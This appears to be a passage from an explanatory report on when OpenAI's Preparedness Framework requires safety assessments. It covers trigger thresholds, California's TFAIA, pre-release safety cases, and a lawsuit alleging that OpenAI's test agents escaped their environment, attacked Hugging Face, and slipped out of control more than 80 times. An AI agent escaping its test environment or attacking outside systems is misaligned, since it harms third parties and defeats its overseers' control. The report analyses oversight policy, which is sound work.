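o3-pro would not get a separate assessment under any trigger in the table. OpenAI made it by giving o3 more computation for each answer, and all four triggers measure something about training or the time since an earlier assessment. GPT-5.5 Pro's results show that leaving out computation per answer can matter. A threshold for pro models would have to count that computation or use test scores.

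Test scores come closest to measuring what the Preparedness Framework covers, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers them to perplexity. A rule could require a report whenever a release, in its most capable setting, beats the last fully tested model by a set margin on any automated test in a Tracked Category. That would have covered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and GPT-5.5 Pro if the margin was small enough. OpenAI would have to run the tests on every release, so releases that missed the margin would be exempt only from a full report. OpenAI would still choose the tests, and a test on which models already score close to 100% would never trigger a report.

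### Complaints and lawsuits

No public complaint or enforcement action appears to have depended on whether a release was covered. The closest is the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the TFAIA, which obliges a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. That dispute was about which safeguards the model needed, and everyone accepted that the framework covered it.

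There has been no public ruling on the allegation, but the case still bears on how OpenAI interprets its rules. Before 2026, disputes over ambiguous sentences in the Preparedness Framework were between OpenAI and its critics. Under California's law, a court could now decide what such a sentence means. That gives OpenAI a reason to write more precisely, but also to promise less.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, not the TFAIA. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from, told the public the tests were under strict control, and failed to follow its own policies. According to the complaint, the company had admitted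 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand it. No court has tested these allegations.

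The suit shows a limit of any reporting rule triggered by a release. At least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was not on sale, so a rule requiring a report at launch would not have produced one on that model before the attack, however precise the threshold. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public material and redacted documents. If the attorney general has difficulty getting details of known incidents, a count of training operations may be no easier to obtain.

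### Reviews that begin before release

OpenAI has started to describe checks that don't depend on a public release. Its November 2026 document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI tests a model's alignment, meaning whether the model does what its developers intend, at the internal deployment stage.

Under this arrangement, a planned step such as letting OpenAI's own staff use a model triggers a review. It is easier to establish whether OpenAI is about to take such a step than whether the model is at the frontier. The version 2 framework already required safeguards during development, but only for models that reach the Critical threshold, which OpenAI can't know until it tests them.

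OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, is more demanding. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers in aviation and nuclear power have to make. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework to codify it.

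The requirement would apply to "frontier" runs, so someone would again have to decide which runs those are. This may be harder before the results are known than at launch, although the company has less to gain from a favourable answer before it has a finished product to sell. OpenAI would also need to say how much of the documentation it will publish. An unpublished safety case may well prevent an accident, but it would not help an outsider find out why a release had no system card.

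The o1, o3 and Codex models gained most of their advantage over GPT-4 from reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not measure. A perplexity threshold for pretraining and a safety case for reinforcement learning would together cover most of the ways OpenAI has made its models more capable. They would still miss o3-pro, which needed no further training.
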